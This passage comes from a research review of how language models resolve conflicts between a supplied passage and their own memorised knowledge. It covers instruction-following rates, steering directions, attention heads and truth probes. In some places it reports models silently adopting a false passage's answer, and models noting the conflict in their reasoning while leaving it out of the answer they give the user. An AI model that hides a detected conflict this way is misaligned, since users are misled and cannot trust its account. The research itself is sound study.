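When told to use only its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 chose its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contained an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. So the passage had a large effect despite the instruction.

The plausible passages came from real texts that disagree, so the passage's answer could be correct. The 33.7% therefore measures how often GPT-5.2 followed the instruction and is little evidence of how often it was right.

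Parametric knowledge also affected answers when models were told to use only the passage. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with agreeing passages. Sun and colleagues call this the largest such gap, but in their results Qwen2.5-14B fell further, from 87.4% to 41.6%. Difficulty reading the passages doesn't seem to explain this drop, because Qwen2.5-14B did slightly better on contradicting passages than on agreeing ones when it only had to copy the relevant sentence.

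Stronger wording did not reliably improve scores. Sun and colleagues compared "Try to answer based on" with "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" in two smaller models. With the stronger wording, Mistral-7B's average score rose from 45.7% to 49.5%, while OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2% to 30.8%. Under the strongest instruction to use its own knowledge, Mistral-7B scored 55.1% when the passage agreed with that knowledge but only 23.1% when the passage plausibly contradicted it.

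The content of the passage mattered more. Adding an explanation of why the passage's answer was correct raised Qwen2.5-14B's score under the passage-only instruction from 70.2% to 85.5%, and lowered its score under the own-knowledge instruction from 25.7% to 4.1%.

Jeripity Venkata found that some newer models comply with source instructions much better. Five models answered 100 questions, mostly about creative works, each accompanied by one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Each model answered every question twice, once under an instruction to use only the passage and once under an instruction to use its own knowledge. The published rate of following the false sentence was 100% for every model under the passage-only instruction and ranged from 6% to 71% under the own-knowledge instruction.

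These percentages seem to leave out answers that matched neither source. A separate breakdown by how well known each question's subject was makes it possible to work out the counts for all 100 questions under the own-knowledge instruction:

| Model | Published rate | False sentence's answer | Answer from training | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 | 61 | 34 |
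| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 | 26 | 11 |

On this reading, Gemini rarely repeated the false sentence, but it gave the answer from training less than half the time. Some of the "neither" answers may be scoring errors, because the study matched strings of at least six characters, which can miss a short surname. The study, which has a single author, also didn't limit the questions to facts that the models knew, and a false sentence about a film doesn't really conflict with a model's knowledge if the model has never encountered the film. On the larger set of 450 questions used for the study's other results, the models answered between 40% and 62% correctly without a passage.

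When told to answer from their own knowledge, DeepSeek V3 and Claude followed the false sentence less often if the subject was well known. DeepSeek V3's rate fell from 76.5% of questions about the least-known subjects to 39.4% of those about the best-known, and Claude's fell from 11.8% to zero.

When no instruction named a source, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the false sentence at least 97% of the time on the study's 450 questions. A passage-only instruction could therefore barely change their answers, and nearly all the difference between the two conditions came from the own-knowledge instruction.

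GPT-5.5 gave 5 false answers out of 100, a much better result than GPT-5.2's in *Task Matters*, but the newer model may not be the main reason. Jeripity Venkata's false passages were single sentences, and the own-knowledge prompt warned about errors. Sun and colleagues used fuller, more plausible passages and gave no such warning. Measuring how much of the improvement comes from the model would require running both models on the same prompts.

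### Asking for both sources

The full probing design also needs an instruction to give both answers, one from each source. Sun and colleagues tested a similar instruction, telling models to combine their own knowledge with the passage and list every correct option. They counted a response as fully right only if it chose both answers. When the contradictions were plausible, none of the five open models chose both more than 2.1% of the time.

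The prompt may be part of the problem, because it doesn't include an explicit instruction to give one answer from each source. It also includes a warning that the passage isn't always reliable, which could lead a model to leave out the passage's answer. A probing experiment would need a more explicit instruction, such as "state what the passage says and then what you know", and researchers would still have to confirm that both answers appear.

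Allowing a model to use both the supplied facts and its own knowledge doesn't reliably get it to answer from what it knows. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) gave two open models facts from a database, but replaced those that lead to the answer with false ones. On questions the models could answer without being given any facts, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right only 8.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 12.0%. The Llama model gave a wrong answer in 19.9% of cases and abstained in most of the others, so it wasn't simply repeating the false facts.

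Pham and Tran then had the models write what they knew in separate notes before answering, and built a system that weighs these notes against the supplied facts. The share of right answers rose to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama.

### Whether models mention the conflict

A model that answers from the passage might still write that the passage contradicts the model's knowledge. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens in five recent models. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a passage. They then added a passage supporting a wrong answer and asked the models to choose an answer and briefly justify it. The prompts didn't tell the models which source to trust.

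Another model, acting as judge, classified about a third of the justifications as mentioning the conflict. Models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep their own answer. The most common failure was silent adoption, where the model took the passage's answer without mentioning the conflict. Models sometimes mentioned the conflict but still adopted the passage's answer, especially Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B.

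Gemini and the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mentioned the conflict more often in the reasoning they wrote before answering than in the justification they gave the user. Claude Sonnet 5 did the opposite. So a model may have detected the conflict even if its answer doesn't warn of it, and a search through the reasoning can miss conflicts mentioned only in the answer.

Luo and colleagues also used more realistic requests, such as updating an emergency department's protocol with a document that recommends the wrong procedure for a stab wound. Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, whose errors a user is also least likely to notice.

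Smaller models acknowledged disagreement even less often. Varlamov and colleagues had two people read 120 responses in which models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had followed a wrong tool output, and none of the responses mentioned the conflict. The required format may have contributed, since it asked for a marked final answer. The prompts in *FutureBench* forbid any explanation. When Lai and Huang revisited 31 of o4-mini's errors and asked it to state what it knew and compare that with the passage, it repeated the false answer in 27 cases and flagged no conflict.

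Telling a model to report disagreements can help, but it may also stop the model from using correct information. Varlamov and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that it could flag a conflict between its own answer and a tool's instead of giving an answer. When its own answer was wrong and the tool's was right, the model then used the tool's answer in 24% of cases, down from 88%.

### Sorting internal readings by the answer

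Models follow source instructions only some of the time, so averaging probe scores over every prompt with the same instruction can lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a model told to use its own knowledge responds as DeepSeek V3 did, with 63 answers from the passage, 26 from training and 11 from neither. Suppose also that the passage is always false, and that the probe's margin is 2 when the model answers from training and −2 when it answers from the passage. If the 11 answers from neither source are left out, the average margin is (26 × 2 − 63 × 2)/89, or about −0.83. The instruction would seem to have reversed the model's representation of truth, when the model had mostly ignored the instruction.

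The researcher should therefore record the answer along with the activations, and compare each question across the two instructions. Some answers will switch from "England" to "France" as instructed, while others will be "England" or "France" both times. Abstentions need their own group because they favour neither source.

If probe scores change on questions whose answers don't switch, the change must come from the instruction or the extra text rather than from a different answer. If scores change only where the answer switches, the probe may be reading the answer the model is about to give.

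Sorting answers by compliance creates another problem, because the groups also differ in other ways. Models follow an own-knowledge instruction more often when the fact is well known or the passage is implausible, and either could also affect a probe's score. A higher margin among compliant answers might only mean that the model knew those facts better. Comparing each question with itself removes this difference, but the result then applies only to the kinds of question on which the model complied.

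A model's answer may not reveal what its activations contain. Varlamov and colleagues found that, in two of four model families, the model's own correct answer was near the top of its internal ranking even as the model gave the tool's wrong answer.

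## How a model chooses between the passage and its memory

A model that can answer either "England" or "France" after the same passage must have some internal way of choosing between them. In three open models, researchers have found a single direction in activation space that controls this choice. Setting the activation's value along that direction switches the answer, even when the prompt contains no instruction. If source instructions work through a direction like this, they could change the answer without changing the model's representation of truth. But the researchers didn't measure that representation, and other experiments suggest that a passage can weaken the answer from memory before the model chooses.

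### The controllable context sensitivity task

Minder and colleagues use a task they call controllable context sensitivity, in which paired prompts have the same passage and question but opposite instructions. After the passage "The capital of France is London", the right answer is Paris when the instruction is "Ignore the context" and London when it is "Only listen to the context". Any difference between the model's activations on the two prompts must come from the instruction.

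They score a model by pair accuracy, which counts a pair only if both answers are right:

pair accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1{M(q, c, listen) = a(q, c)} × 1{M(q, c, ignore) = a(q)}

Here M is the model's answer to question q after passage c, a(q, c) is the passage's answer, and a(q) is the answer from memory. Each 1{…} equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all N pairs. A model that always copies the passage gets half the prompts right but has a pair accuracy of 0.

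Many models follow source instructions only some of the time, as Jeripity Venkata found, so Minder and colleagues first trained their models on the task. Fine-tuning only the attention components on 2,048 examples brought the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and Gemma-2 9B to pair accuracies of 85% to 95%. Putting ten worked examples in the prompt did nearly as well for Llama, at about 88%. Both methods did much worse on arithmetic, where the model has to calculate with the passage's false premise instead of copying an answer. For example, the passage might state that 5 = 9 and the question ask for (5 + 1)/2.

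### Swapping attention outputs between prompts

Minder and colleagues assumed that a model has to do three things to solve the task: get an answer from memory, get one from the passage, and decide between them. To find the layers involved, they ran the fine-tuned Llama model on two prompts and copied attention outputs at the last token position from the first run into the second. If the second run gives the first run's answer, the copied outputs must contain information that determines that answer.

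Their search copies more and more layers until the first run's answer becomes highly probable somewhere in the network, and then drops the early layers it doesn't need. If later layers push the answer back down, the search adds those as well. The table shows the results for the model's 32 layers. (An earlier version of the paper gave slightly different layers, which the researchers had picked by hand.)

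| What differs between the two prompts | What the swap traces | Layers whose attention outputs switch the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | The choice of source | 12 to 16 |
| The country in the question, with "Ignore the context" in both | The memory answer | Mainly 13 to 18, plus 24 |
| The city in the passage, with "Only listen to the context" in both | The passage's answer | 24 and later |

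Layers 12 to 16 might carry the chosen answer, or they might carry only the instruction, which later layers use to fetch the answer. The results favour the second possibility for the passage's answer, because after the swap "London" stays improbable until after layer 24. The evidence is less clear for the memory answer, which arrives at nearly the same layers as the instruction. Neither answer transferred well unless the swap included layer 24, and Minder and colleagues suggest that this layer reads the instruction and loads the matching answer.

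### A single direction that sets which answer wins

They then looked for the instruction in the activation after layer 16. They assumed that it occupies a single direction u, a vector of length 1, and swapped only the part of the activation that lies along it:

h_new = h − (u·h)u + (u·h′)u

Here h is the activation under one instruction and h′ is the activation under the other. They fitted u, without changing the model's weights, so that this swap would make the model give the answer the second instruction calls for.

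Next, they removed the instruction from the prompt and replaced u·h′ with a fixed number: 6 to answer from the passage, −6 to answer from memory. The fine-tuned Llama model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% with written instructions. Because the number is the same for every question, it can't encode a particular answer, such as "Paris" or "Rome". The direction therefore selects a source, and the answer has to come from somewhere else.

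The same direction worked in some versions of Llama that had never trained on the task. In the ordinary instruction-tuned model, it gave a pair accuracy of 73% with no examples in the prompt, well above what written instructions achieved. In the base model, which has had no training to follow instructions, it gave 0% without examples, but with ten examples the base model did better than the fine-tuned one. The direction was relatively ineffective in a fine-tuned version of the base model, possibly because that model's weights differ most from the model where the researchers found the direction. Mistral and Gemma each have their own direction that works in much the same way.

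### Whether a model uses such a direction by itself

Minder and colleagues fitted the direction u so that setting its value would switch the model's answers, but the unedited model may rarely use u. They have some evidence that the model does normally use it, because the better a version of Llama was at the task, the further apart the two written instructions pushed its activations along u, with a correlation of 0.908.

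In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested normal use more directly, but they varied how authoritative a claim sounded and gave no source instruction. For example, they wrote "The grass is definitely purple" in one prompt and called the same claim "an unverified rumor" in another, then asked for the colour of grass in both. Qwen2.5-7B gave the passage's answer for 90% of the high-authority claims and 14% of the low-authority ones.

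To find an authority direction, the researchers compared the model's average activations for high-authority and low-authority claims. They used only claims that agreed with the model's memory, so the search involved no conflict between passage and memory. Adding four times the average difference to the activations for low-authority prompts raised the share of passage answers from 14% to 76%, which shows that the direction can steer the model. To test whether the model uses the direction, they then swapped its naturally occurring values between the two kinds of prompt at eight layers.

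They report that these swaps closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. However, they add the effects of swapping each way and divide by a single gap, so a complete switch would score 200%. On average, each swap closed about 34%, 28% and 15% of the gap. Swaps along random directions did almost nothing, so these models seem to use the authority direction, but it accounts for less than half of the effect.

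The direction also carried over poorly to other kinds of question. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction found on colours scored 9% on the same measure, compared with 57% for one found on materials. The researchers also applied a direction found on questions about countries to questions about states, and the other way round. It still separated high from low authority almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.995, but swapping values along it at any one layer hardly changed the answers. Minder and colleagues' selector carried over better. On other datasets, including arithmetic, it worked about as well as written instructions or better.

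### Attention heads and neurons linked to one source

Earlier work looked for separate components that produce each answer. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. They told GPT-2 XL and GPT-J that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital, with no instruction to prefer either source. In the middle and late layers they found memory heads, which bring the learned answer to the last token position, and context heads, which bring the passage's answer. Switching off the heads that worked against memory raised the share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models. Switching off those that worked against the passage raised the share of passage answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

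Jin and colleagues also tried to control the models with instructions, alone and combined with switching off heads. Instructions alone gave erratic results. On questions about capitals, a prompt asking GPT-2 XL to answer from memory cut its share of memory answers from 59.2% to 12.5%. The heads show how the two answers compete, but the experiment doesn't show how an instruction would determine which one the model gives. The heads' roles are also less distinct than their names suggest. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that a component that supplies passage information may also contribute to memory answers.

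Entropy neurons are a few neurons that strongly affect how spread out the model's output probabilities are but only moderately affect how words rank. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether the entropy neurons in the last layer reduce copying from the passage. Their prompts state a falsehood and then start the same sentence again, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". In the small model Phi-1.5, they fixed 12 of these neurons at their average values so that the neurons could no longer respond to the prompt.

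When Tighidet and colleagues held entropy neurons fixed in Phi-1.5, only 0.4% of the prompts it had answered from memory switched to the passage's answer, compared with 0.2% for random sets of neurons. The effect was larger on prompts where the model had given neither answer: 2.5% switched to the passage's answer, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Entropy neurons may slightly reduce copying, but their effect is far too small for them to be the mechanism that chooses between the passage and memory. The researchers didn't vary an instruction either.

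### Answers that lead in the middle layers and lose later

A model can rank the correct answer first at an intermediate layer and still output a different one. In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activation and ranks the words it would produce. In 282 of 500 conflict cases, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but wasn't the model's final answer. In 128 of those, it stayed first until the last layer. Ma and colleagues attribute these errors to MLP layers that overwrite information from the passage with memorized facts.

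In these cases the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong, whereas in the Paris example the passage is false and the suppressed answer would be the one from memory. Ma and colleagues didn't vary an instruction, so their result doesn't show that telling a model to use the passage suppresses a memory answer that was already leading.

Minder and colleagues saw a memory answer become less probable late in the network, but in an artificial setting. When they copied attention outputs from a question about one country into a question about another, the first country's capital became probable between layers 17 and 23, and then layer 24 lowered its probability. Both prompts said "Ignore the context", and layer 24 was still processing the second question, so it may have replaced the first country's capital with the second's. Varlamov and colleagues found that some models given false tool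 outputs still ranked their own correct answer highly, which is better evidence that a memory answer can survive.

### Whether both answers exist before the choice

Minder and colleagues changed the activation only at the last token position, so everything the model had stored at the passage and question tokens was the same under both selector settings. For 83% of pairs, one setting produced the passage's answer and the other produced the memory answer. Both answers must therefore have been recoverable after layer 16, either from earlier positions or from facts stored in the later layers. This does not establish that the model computes both answers and then uses the instruction to pick one.

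At the last position, though, the model makes the choice before the passage's answer reaches that position. The selector seems to work more by specifying which answer to retrieve than by choosing between two finished answers.

Ordinary recall may work in a similar way. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, asked Qwen-2.5-3B which continent a country is in. They separated a direction that represents the country in the question from those that represent continents. Reversing the country direction changed the continent information in later layers while that information was still forming. A related test found no such sustained effect in Llama. The questions also came without a conflicting passage or an instruction about which source to use, so this is only an analogy.

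A passage may also keep the memory answer from forming fully. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied models that accept images as well as text. Each prompt contained a false passage about a person, building or artwork, then the subject's name or picture, then a question. Most of the models gave the memory answer more often when the prompt used a picture instead of a name. The gap was widest when Gemma-3-12B had to say which country a building is in. It answered from memory 2% of the time with names and 83% of the time with pictures.

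To explain this, Paraselli and colleagues kept information in the passage from reaching the name's token positions. The models shifted strongly towards the memory answer. When the researchers also restored the MLP outputs from the ordinary run, most of the shift disappeared, so the passage had been weakening the MLPs' retrieval of facts about the name in that run. The passage seems to leave retrieval intact for pictures because the model needs more layers to recognize what they show. When the researchers fed a picture's late-layer activations back into the first layer, the share of memory answers fell close to the level for names.

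This counts against the idea that a model always finishes both answers and then chooses. It is still compatible with the steering results, since a weakened memory may be enough to produce the answer once something selects it. Paraselli and colleagues didn't vary the instruction about which source to use, so we don't know whether telling a model to use its own knowledge would undo the weakening. In Minder and colleagues' prompts, the instruction comes before the question, so it could in principle affect retrieval.

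### The selector and the truth direction

The model may have both answers available without representing either as true. To answer "France", it needs a learned link from Paris to France, but it doesn't have to assess the statement "Paris is in France". It can also retrieve "England" from the passage, but that alone isn't evidence that it represents "Paris is in England" as true. A high rank under the logit lens has the same limitation, because it measures how close the model is to producing a word.

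The selector could therefore determine only which source the model answers from, while a representation of world truth stays intact elsewhere in the activations. Or later layers could build their representation of truth from whichever answer the selector picks, so that "Paris is in England" is represented as true. The model would give the same answers in both cases, and Minder and colleagues' results fit either.

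An obvious next step is to measure the angle between the selector u and a truth direction w. None of these studies did, and there seems to be no published measurement. Adarsh and colleagues report the closest result, the angle between truth vectors with and without a passage, but it doesn't involve a selector.

The angle would also be less informative than it sounds. Suppose the selector works at the end of a statement as it does at the end of a question, and let h be the statement's activation at layer 16. Setting the selector to 6 and then to −6 gives these truth scores:

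passage setting: w·h − (u·h)(w·u) + 6(w·u)

memory setting: w·h − (u·h)(w·u) − 6(w·u)

The two scores differ by 12(w·u), which is the same for every statement. If w also has length 1 and its cosine with u is 0.2, switching from memory to passage raises every score by 2.4 and leaves the AUROC and the margins unchanged. Flipping the selector can't reverse the ranking of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in England" at that layer, whatever the angle between w and u.

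If the selector direction were at a right angle to the truth direction, the scores at layer 16 would be identical under both settings. Later layers could still represent the statement differently, because they respond to the selector.

A more useful experiment would leave out the instruction, set the selector first to the passage and then to memory, and apply a frozen world-truth probe to the later layers each time. If the answers switched while the probe kept ranking "Paris is in France" higher, the selector would be changing which source the model answers from without changing what the probe reads. If the ranking reversed too, researchers would still have to find out whether the representations of the statements had changed or the probe had been reading the selected answer all along.

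## What truth probes read after a passage when no source is named

A prompt with a source instruction usually also contains a passage, which can change a truth probe's scores on its own. Measuring the instruction's effect therefore requires scores for the same passage without the instruction. Several studies come close to measuring this baseline, all on open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. In these studies, probe scores change with what earlier text asserts, even when the probes' training data contained no such text. Scores also change after text unrelated to the statement being scored.

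### Why earlier text might matter

False claims tend to cluster in the same documents, so a model that detects one can better predict the next. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) checked for this clustering in news articles where annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the event mentions were marked certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

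They then trained small models on pairs of facts. With probability ρ, both facts in a pair were correct, and otherwise both had random answers. If there are many possible answers, a model that can tell which case it is in lowers its average loss on the second fact by about

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the pairs are correct and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models learned to separate true from false pairs linearly. They memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the separation appeared after about 7,500. A probe could detect the separation at the second fact's subject, before the model had seen that fact's answer, so the probe was detecting whether the earlier text was true. A probe on a real statement might pick up some of the same signal from a preceding passage.

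Llama-3-8B assigned 4.55 times as much probability to the correct answer about which language someone speaks after two true sentences of the same kind as after two false ones. This result concerns the model's output rather than a probe's score, but it suggests that a false passage could affect a probe either by contradicting the fact in question or by making the whole text look unreliable.

### Affirming or denying a premise

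Schouten and colleagues measured how a probe's score for one statement, the hypothesis, changes when a related statement, the premise, comes before it. In one example, the premise is "December is during the winter for New York" and the hypothesis is that New York's shortest days are in December. The prompt labels the premise correct, labels it incorrect, or omits it, and has no instruction about whether to trust the text.

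Let p(h) be the probe's probability for the hypothesis alone, p(h; q⁺) its probability after an affirmed premise, and p(h; q⁻) its probability after a denied one. The premise effect is

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

If the model accepts whatever the text asserts, affirming and denying the premise should push the hypothesis in opposite directions. If the model relies on its own estimate of the premise, it should make no difference whether the text says "correct" or "incorrect". Schouten and colleagues define an error score for each expectation (the names here replace their labels, E3 and E4):

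assertion error = max{(p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0}

own-estimate error = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

Suppose p(h) is 0.5 and affirming the premise raises it to 0.8. If denying the premise lowers p(h) to 0.3, the assertion error is 0 and the own-estimate error is 1.67, which fits a model that accepts what the text asserts. If denying the premise also raises p(h) to 0.8, the assertion error is 1 and the own-estimate error is 0, which fits a model that relies on its own estimate.

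They used two kinds of data. One is school science questions with supporting facts, where the right answer follows from the premises and the wrong answer contradicts them. The other is descriptions of pictures that the model can't see. They trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses preceded by affirmed premises. The table shows results for two sizes of Llama 2, using probes built from the difference of class means, each at its most accurate layer. The probabilities are averages over hypotheses that follow from the premise.

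| Model and data | Probe trained | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" | Assertion error | Own-estimate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, science | without premises | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| 7B, science | with premises | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| 13B, science | without premises | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 1.39 |
| 13B, science | with premises | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 1.33 |
| 7B, pictures | without premises | 0.61 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
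| 7B, pictures | with premises | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 13B, pictures | without premises | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 13B, pictures | with premises | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

On the science questions, the assertion error is the smaller of the two in every row, so the probes, including those trained without premises, mostly respond as if the model accepts what the text asserts. In the earlier toy model, passage truth is a separate number, which is 0 when there is no passage. A difference-of-means probe trained without passages would give that number no weight and so ignore passages. The real probes do respond to premises, so the premise must affect the activations along the direction that already separates true from false statements. Schouten and colleagues also found no layer where a probe was better than chance but insensitive to premises. Llama 2 may contain a separate record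 of what it would represent as true without the text, but these probes didn't find one.

The science premises are true, so a text that denies them is false, which makes denial the closest case here to a conflict passage. With the probes trained without premises, right answers still averaged slightly higher after a denial (0.54 and 0.57) than wrong ones (0.46 and 0.43). But a denial only removes a reason for the right answer. Denying that December is in New York's winter, for example, doesn't imply that the shortest days are in June, so the test doesn't show what happens when a passage asserts the wrong answer.

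The picture results are harder to interpret. In the 7B model, with a probe trained without premises, calling a description incorrect raised the probe's score for the matching hypothesis slightly more than calling it correct. The probe may be responding to the mention of a matching description, whether or not the text endorses it. The result also looks like reliance on the model's own estimate, but the model has little to base an estimate on because it can't see the picture.

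Instruction tuning also seems to affect probe scores. Schouten and colleagues compared OLMo-7B with its instruction-tuned version, using probes trained on science hypotheses without premises. In the later layers, the tuned model's scores depended more on whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true. This is only one pair of models, but instruction-tuned models are the ones people usually give source instructions to.

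### Text with no bearing on the statement

Schouten and colleagues tested how much of the premise effect came from the premise's meaning by replacing the premise with random letters, such as "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk", or with an unrelated statement. They divided the size of the resulting change in the hypothesis's probability by the size of the premise effect. A ratio of 1 means the replacement changed the probability as much as the real premise did.

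Among the probes in the table, those trained without premises had ratios from 0.68 to 1.48, and those trained with premises had ratios from 0.46 to 0.70. The larger model did no better overall. In the 13B model, the output of a probe trained on science hypotheses alone changed more after random letters than after the relevant facts (a ratio of 1.48).

Some of these ratios may exaggerate the problem, because dividing by a small premise effect gives a large ratio, and the probes trained without premises had the smaller effects. Some of the "unrelated" science statements were also on topic, such as "State of matter means physical state" before a question about plasma, but the random letters had no such connection. The probability p(h) combines the scores for two versions of the hypothesis, one called correct and one called incorrect, in the way that contrast-consistent search combines "Yes"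 and "No". A change that raises both scores equally cancels out, so the random letters must have changed the gap between the two scores, although not necessarily their order. Schouten and colleagues conclude that the scores are too incoherent to count as evidence of what a model believes.

A request that contains no information can move a probe's score. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to separate right from wrong answers to trivia questions, froze it, and applied it again after the user had asked the model to answer once more. Qwen2.5-7B stayed wrong on 81 items, covering 80 different questions, and the probe's score rose on 79 of those questions. The rise also appeared on questions the probe hadn't been trained on. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise. In four other models, the rise didn't hold up on new questions, so it may have come from testing the probe on its own training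 questions.

### Moving a premise along the truth direction

These results show that probe scores change with the premise, but not how the premise affects them. To test this, Schouten and colleagues took prompts with an affirmed premise and edited Llama-2-13B's activations at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. They shifted these activations towards the false end of the truth direction in layers 8 to 14, then measured the probe's score for the hypothesis, which comes later in the prompt.

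Hypotheses that followed from the premise became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and hypotheses that contradicted it became more probable. If the edit had just carried over to later positions, both groups would have become less probable. The opposite shifts are good evidence that the model uses where the premise lies along this direction when it processes the hypothesis.

The effect is modest compared with the 28-point difference between affirming and denying a premise that the table shows for the 13B probe trained with science premises. Much of a premise's influence may therefore work through other mechanisms. The experiment also measured only a probe score, so it doesn't show that the edit would change the model's answer.

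### How a passage turns the truth vector

Adarsh and colleagues studied longer passages, including fact checks, film synopses and legal bills, in four instruction-tuned models. They subtracted the activation before a false completion from the one before a true completion, once with the passage and once without, and measured the angle between the two resulting vectors.

In all four models, the angle starts near 90 degrees in the early layers and then falls, though never to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, it begins to fall around layer 9 and is smallest near layer 15. In the smaller Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, it stays high until layers 14 to 16 and is smallest between layers 20 and 25. After the minimum, it levels off for most datasets, but in every model except SmolLM3-3B it rises again for political fact checks and for passages that contradict parametric knowledge.

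The right angles in the early layers probably have little to do with truth. Adarsh and colleagues' probes were usually inaccurate there, and Poulis and colleagues found that probes from early layers point in different directions and may detect surface features, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. The middle layers are more informative, because probes can detect truth there and the passage still produces an angle.

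Contradicting passages produced larger angles than agreeing ones. But the contradicting passages were also longer, averaging 82 words compared with 51, and any added text can turn the vector. Adarsh and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with five kinds of irrelevant text, from random characters to passages belonging to other statements. The table shows how many degrees further the real passage turned the vector at the last layer than the irrelevant text did, given as a range over the five kinds. It also shows the ratio of the vector's squared length with the passage to its squared length without one.

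| Model | Extra angle, contradicting | Extra angle, agreeing | Squared length, contradicting | Squared length, agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 to 22.4 | −10.3 to 2.5 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12.5 to 16.7 | 0.1 to 4.9 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.8 to 8.5 | −9.1 to −1.5 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.0 to 4.9 | −3.1 to 1.7 | 1.26 | 1.16 |

A contradicting passage clearly turned the vector further than irrelevant text did in Llama and Mistral, but the difference was small in Qwen and SmolLM. An agreeing passage often turned the vector less than irrelevant text did. So an angle between the vectors with and without a passage isn't by itself evidence that the model has taken in the passage's claims.

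At the last layer, the larger changes that Adarsh and colleagues report for contradicting passages hold for the angle, but the vector was longer with agreeing passages in three of the four models (the Mistral values were not significantly above 1). A small change to the toy model would produce both patterns. Suppose passage truth doesn't have its own number but lies along (0.6, 0.8), so that it partly overlaps with world truth at (1, 0). Without a passage, the difference between the true and false cases is (2, 0). An agreeing passage adds (1.2, 1.6) and a contradicting one subtracts it:

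agreeing: (3.2, 1.6), an angle of 27 degrees and a squared length 3.2 times as large

contradicting: (0.8, −1.6), an angle of 63 degrees and a squared length 0.8 times as large

If passage truth were at a right angle to world truth, both angles would be 45 degrees and the lengths would be equal. Nobody has tested this explanation, and SmolLM doesn't fit it. It is consistent with the finding that probes trained without premises still respond to premises. That finding also suggests that the two kinds of truth share part of a direction.

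Adarsh and colleagues acknowledge that their four models may not have learned all the facts that the passages contradict. The passages come from a collection built around the knowledge of larger models.

### The instructed choice inside the vector

A more basic problem with treating this vector as a truth vector is that the prompts tell the model which side to take. To get a true and a false completion for the same statement, Adarsh and colleagues tell the model to support the statement in one prompt and refute it in the other, though neither prompt names a source.

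A simple formula shows what this does. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 if the prompt says to support the statement and −1 if it says to refute it. Suppose the activation before the completion is

a = t·d + s·c + ts·f

Here d is the direction for the statement's truth, c is the direction for the instructed choice, and f is the direction for whether the coming completion will be true. The completion is true when s equals t, because the model is then supporting a true statement or refuting a false one. Subtracting the false case from the true case gives

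v = 2t·c + 2f

The direction d has disappeared. The same statement appears in both prompts, so any representation of the statement itself as true or false cancels out. The instructed choice remains, possibly along with some representation of whether the completion will be true.

Adarsh and colleagues calculate an angle for each statement and then average the angles, so c stays in. Averaging v itself over equal numbers of true and false statements would remove c, because the sign of c changes with t. Suppose c and f are at right angles and equally long, and a passage triples c while leaving f alone. The angle is then 27 degrees, and the squared length is five times as large. The truth vector would seem to have turned and grown, although the passage changed only how strongly the model represents the side it has to take.

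In all four models, the angle also correlated only weakly with the change in the gap between the output probabilities of "True" and "False". The correlation for the change in length was stronger, at 0.6 to 0.8 in the middle layers, but only on some datasets.

### Probes trained on plain facts

Bao and colleagues avoided the problem of the instructed choice. They trained probes on plain statements about topics such as animals and cities, then applied them to fixed answers that followed a passage. One test used 1,000 science questions, each with the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. Another used yes-or-no questions, with half the answers flipped. The last used news articles, each followed by either a good summary or one containing made-up details.

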